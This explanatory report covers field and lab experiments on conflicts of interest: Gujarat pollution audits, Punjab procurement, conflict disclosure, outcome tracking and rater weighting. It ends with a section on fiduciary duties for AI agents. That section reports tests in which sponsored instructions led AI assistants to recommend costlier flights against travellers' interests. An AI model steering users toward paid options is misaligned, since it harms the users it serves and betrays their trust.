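Under the old system, 59% of the repeat readings were above the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' own readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal, and the new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest firms.

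About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those in the comparison group. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the average effect. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

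The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Cutting the link between pay and verdict, as the FTC settlements try to do for pharmacy benefit managers, may therefore achieve less if nobody checks the verdicts.

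Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and the people who repeat the readings might eventually start colluding with the auditors. The experiment also relied on a quantity that a second person could measure soon afterwards. A mortgage lender could similarly have a second appraiser value one house in five, and a user of translation agents could have a human check one document in five. But a second person can't repeat a measurement of how well a contractor "managed" a software project.

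### Bonuses and discretion for purchasing officers

An experiment in Pakistan reduced the supervision of officials who buy standard supplies for public offices. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), by the economists Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat, covers 600 of these procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab province. The officers normally needed approval from a government monitor before they could pay a supplier, and the monitor could ask for more documents and delay the payment.

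The researchers randomly assigned officers to four groups. The first got more autonomy, with cash for small purchases that needed no prior approval and a fixed list of the documents the monitor could demand. The second could earn bonuses for getting good value for money. The third got both, and the fourth carried on as before.

Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect on average but lowered prices where the monitor was prompt. This is probably because an officer whose suppliers are always paid late can't bargain for a good price, even if she wants the bonus.

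This fits the Italian finding that most waste was passive. It also suggests that making it easier for officials to grade federal contractors honestly may be cheaper than rewarding them for it. In the earlier invented example, an honest low grade took an official 18 hours on average, mostly because of possible disputes. A small bonus would not make up for that time, but fewer layers of review and a shorter list of required evidence might reduce it.

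The Pakistani study measured the prices of standard goods, however, and an official with more freedom to grade contractors also has more freedom to favour friends. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the experiment, acknowledges that autonomy might attract dishonest officers and recommends rigorous audits after the purchase. The repeat readings in Gujarat similarly left the auditor free to do the job and checked a sample of the results afterwards, whereas the monitors in Punjab checked paperwork before officers could pay a supplier.

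### Telling people about the conflict

Disclosure is cheaper than either of these reforms and leaves the payments in place. The hope is that people who know about a conflict of interest will discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* and found that disclosure could make matters worse.

Cain describes the experiment in detail in his doctoral dissertation. Of the 147 students who took part, some acted as advisers and examined each jar closely. The others, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the jar's value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. For half of the second group, the estimator could read how the adviser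 was paid in a note in large bold type under the suggestion.

| Advisers' incentive | Average suggestion (true average $18.16) |
|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.48 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 |

The conflict raised the average suggestion by $3.68 when it was secret and by $7.68 when the estimator knew about it. After disclosure, an estimator who subtracted the $3.68 bias found under secrecy from the conflicted advisers' average suggestion would still have guessed $20.48, which is $2.32 above the true average. The estimators did discount the advice, but by too little. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure lowered the estimators' earnings and raised the advisers'.

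The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or they may have felt less guilty about giving biased advice because they had given a warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found support for both explanations. People judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group held back because they feared the estimator would ignore them. The main result also held when students estimated the prices of real houses in Pittsburgh.

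Even a blunt warning may not help people discount a number they have already seen. Cain's dissertation reports a quiz in which 112 students considered a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low before giving their own. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up, or down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, but the warnings had no detectable effect.

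Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two dice games, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the person chose the worse game. When these advisers recommended it without disclosing their interest, 52% of people followed the advice, compared with 81% when they disclosed it. After disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser, or worried that refusing would look like an accusation. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, presents this pressure as a burden on the people disclosure is supposed to protect. The pressure eased when people could choose in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser. Shoppers may feel much less embarrassed about refusing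 a chatbot's advice than a person's.

Later experiments found that disclosure reduced bias under some conditions. Koch and Schmidt found this when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised got feedback, Church and Kuang when people could punish bad advice, and Sah when advisers were reminded of a duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these designs made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Many advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so an answer outside it was plainly a lie. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug may sincerely think it is the best one. Cain has an interest in defending his own result, but the objection is a good one wherever the right answer is uncertain. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment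 in which advisers had reputations to protect, and they still warn that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse. They suggest it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Outside the laboratory, sellers can avoid the disclosure. Agarwal (2011), in *Role of Financial Intermediaries in the Indian Life Insurance Sector*, reports that most Indians who buy life insurance prefer to use an agent. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, found that these agents overwhelmingly recommended high-commission policies that were worse in every respect than an available alternative. In July 2010, India began requiring agents to disclose their commissions on one type of policy that combines insurance with an investment. Agents responded by recommending other high-commission policies that the rule did not cover.

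In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, disclosure makes sellers cut their commissions, but those sellers can't switch to products that the disclosure rule doesn't cover. A rule that covered every competing product would be a fairer test of the theory. Labels for paid items in AI tools' results would have a similar problem if they covered items from advertising networks but not the links that operators add themselves.

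Disclosure works better when people can compare the biased advice with something else. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which an unbiased second opinion helped people discount biased advice, but only if they received both together, each came with a disclosure, and the biased advice was clearly biased. They also note that disclosure tends to help more by changing the behaviour of those who must disclose than by changing readers' decisions.

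### Recording what happened to the end user

None of these remedies measures how long a boiler repair lasted, so someone has to ask the tenant, preferably months later and without going through the property manager or the repair firm. The record needs only a job number, the firm's name and whether the boiler has failed again.

Tenants who reply to a survey may not be typical. If 20% of repairs fail within six months, and 60% of the tenants with failed boilers reply but only 20% of the others do, 43% of the replies will report a failure. The survey could still rank the firms correctly if tenants with the same outcome are equally likely to reply whichever firm they had. It will mislead if one firm reminds only its satisfied customers. Calling a random sample of tenants until they answer costs more per reply but avoids much of this bias.

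Small firms' ratings will also take longer to become reliable. Suppose boilers fail again after 10% of one firm's repairs and 20% of another's. After 25 repairs each, the better firm has about a one-in-five chance of looking no better than the other. After 100 each, the chance is about 3%. Results also depend on the work, so ratings should be adjusted somewhat for firms that take on the oldest boilers.

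### Publishing attributes instead of one score

The manager could publish what he knows about each firm and let users apply their own weights. In the next example, a day without heating costs a shop $300 and a tenant $40, and a repeat failure costs either of them $1,000.

| | Firm X | Firm Y |
|---|---|---|
| Days to finish the repair | 1 | 4 |
| Boilers that fail again within six months | 20% | 5% |
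| Expected cost to the shop | $500 | $1,250 |
| Expected cost to the tenant | $240 | $210 |

The shop should hire X and the tenant should hire Y, so any single ranking would mislead one of them, even if the rater were honest. With two published figures, both can choose the right supplier without knowing the manager's priorities.

Few people want to do this sum for twenty firms and ten attributes, but an AI agent can do it quickly if its user tells it what matters to her. Otherwise, the agent will choose the weights itself.

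The attributes also have to be measured, because an official who dreads a dispute can be as lenient in separate grades for quality, schedule and cost as in a single grade. Suppliers will concentrate on whichever attributes are listed, as defence contractors would have done under the plan to record only their failures. For example, a repair firm that can't improve its failure rate might start refusing old boilers.

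### Giving more weight to raters with a good record

If several people rate the same suppliers, outcomes can show whose ratings deserve the most attention. Three property managers have scored a large group of repair firms, and someone has since recorded how long each firm's repairs lasted. Manager A's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the results, B's 0.3 and C's 0. If each score reflects the true result plus an independent error, the best weight for each manager is proportional to

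ρ / (1 − ρ²).

That gives 0.94 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, or 74%, 26% and 0% of the total. The table applies the weights to two firms, P and Q, whose scores are in standard deviations from the average.

| | Manager A | Manager B | Manager C | Equal weights | Weights by record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with results | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Firm P | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
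| Firm Q | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 | −0.02 |

With equal weights, Q ranks first because C likes it, although C's scores have never predicted how long a repair lasts. Weighting by record puts P first. If the average firm's repairs last 24 months with a standard deviation of 6, P's should last about 28 months and Q's about 24. Over many choices from lists of twenty firms, a tenant who hired the top scorer would get repairs that last about 31 months with weighting by record, compared with 29.5 months with equal weights.

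The calculation requires each rater's own scores, recorded before the results were known. The researchers who saw only how many pension consultants recommended each fund could not have done it, because they had totals rather than individual scores. It also requires results from someone other than the raters, and both sets of records must identify suppliers in the same way. The ERC-8004 registry for AI agents has the individual scores but not the results.

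Measuring a rater's record takes many suppliers. With results for 20 firms, a rater whose scores are worthless could easily show a correlation anywhere between −0.45 and 0.45, so rater C might look better than rater B by luck. With 100 firms, the range narrows to about ±0.2. New raters have no record, and other raters' records may be short, so it is safer to keep the weights closer to equal until the records cover enough firms.

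Some of the results should also come from firms with low scores, because a good rater can look mediocre when judged only on the firms that were hired. Sending one job in twenty to a randomly chosen firm would fix this. The drawbacks would be modest for boiler repairs, but patients would have good reason to object to having their insulin chosen that way.

The simple formula also goes wrong when raters share their errors. If a fourth manager copies A's scores with small changes, the formula gives him nearly as much weight as A and counts the same opinion twice. A fuller version, *R*⁻¹*r*, corrects for this. Here *r* lists each rater's correlation with the results, and *R* holds the raters' correlations with one another. Either version can give a rater negative weight. If one manager's favourites reliably turn out badly, perhaps because he favours firms that pay him, his praise becomes evidence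 against a firm. He could then harm a firm by praising it, so zero is a sensible minimum weight.

The accuracy bonus in Gujarat used a similar record, but to set auditors' pay instead of deciding how far to trust each report. Its formula averaged the gaps between an auditor's readings and the repeats, so a reading that was too high for one pollutant could offset one that was too low for another. That made it better at detecting consistent bias than carelessness. Re-weighting reports does not discourage a biased rater unless he gains from having influence, and using the record for both pay and weighting could work well.

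### A duty of loyalty for AI agents

Several groups want AI agents to owe their users loyalty, as lawyers and financial advisers often owe their clients. *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit*, by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, describes "loyalty by design", a set of early principles it is helping to develop with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. They cover how agents should disclose incentives and manage conflicts of interest, and whether users can take their recorded preferences to another agent. Under the principles, agents would also be judged by measurable results for consumers. Consumer Reports has built its own AI adviser, AskCR, on its product tests and would benefit if buyers came to value independence more.

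The test against consumer results is the most ambitious part, because an agent could disclose every commission and still buy the wrong laptop. It would require outcome records like those described above. Letting users take their preferences to another agent could also help, since someone who has spent a year teaching an agent her tastes may otherwise tolerate a lot of bias before switching.

In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026), of the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, propose applying the fiduciary duties of human agents to AI agents. An assistant asked to book a holiday would then have to find the cheapest flight that met the traveller's criteria instead of the one with the biggest kickback. They cite the flight-booking tests of sponsored recommendations, which are strong evidence that instructions can make a model act against its user's interests. They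 also cite Walmart's statement that shoppers who use its assistant, Sparky, spend roughly 35% more than those who do not. This is weaker evidence, because people with a lot to buy may be more likely to use an assistant.

A common objection to such a duty is that it is too vague. "The cheapest flight that fits" is easy to check, but a tenant's best interest in a boiler repair is not, so a company could defend almost any choice of firm. Owens and Law expect AI companies to argue that loyalty is too hard to specify in systems this complex. They reply that if a company can't ensure good faith, that is a reason not to release the agent. This is a fair answer to a company that can't control its product, but it is less convincing when reasonable people disagree about what the user wants. Courts face the same difficulty with human advisers and deal with it case by case, which is slow.

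If a free assistant earns $30 a year per user from commissions, a ban on them would force the company to replace that income with a subscription or with advertisements kept separate from its answers, or else to cut the service. Some users would lose access. But a traveller who took the sponsor's flight in those tests paid about $700 extra, enough to cover a $30 annual subscription for more than twenty years.

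A duty also has to be enforced. American estate agents owe their clients a duty, but it does not seem to have prevented steering, and no single client could tell which homes her agent had left out.

AI agents are easier to test for the influence of payments, because an investigator can repeat the same request with and without the payment, which is impossible with a doctor. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain airline in 30% of 1,000 trials when nobody pays it and in 36% of another 1,000 when the airline pays. The difference of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the investigator would need access to the operator's instructions and payments, and would have to test the version that customers use.

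A duty of loyalty would not cover every failure. An unpaid agent that takes the first offer or relies on a misleading badge is careless rather than disloyal. Under agency law, human agents also owe a separate duty of care, and lawmakers would need to decide how much searching and checking to expect of software.

They would also have to decide whom the agent must serve. If an employer's AI agent chooses a drug plan, a duty of loyalty to the agent's user protects the employer. The agent could fully satisfy that duty by moving a patient's medicine to a more expensive tier.
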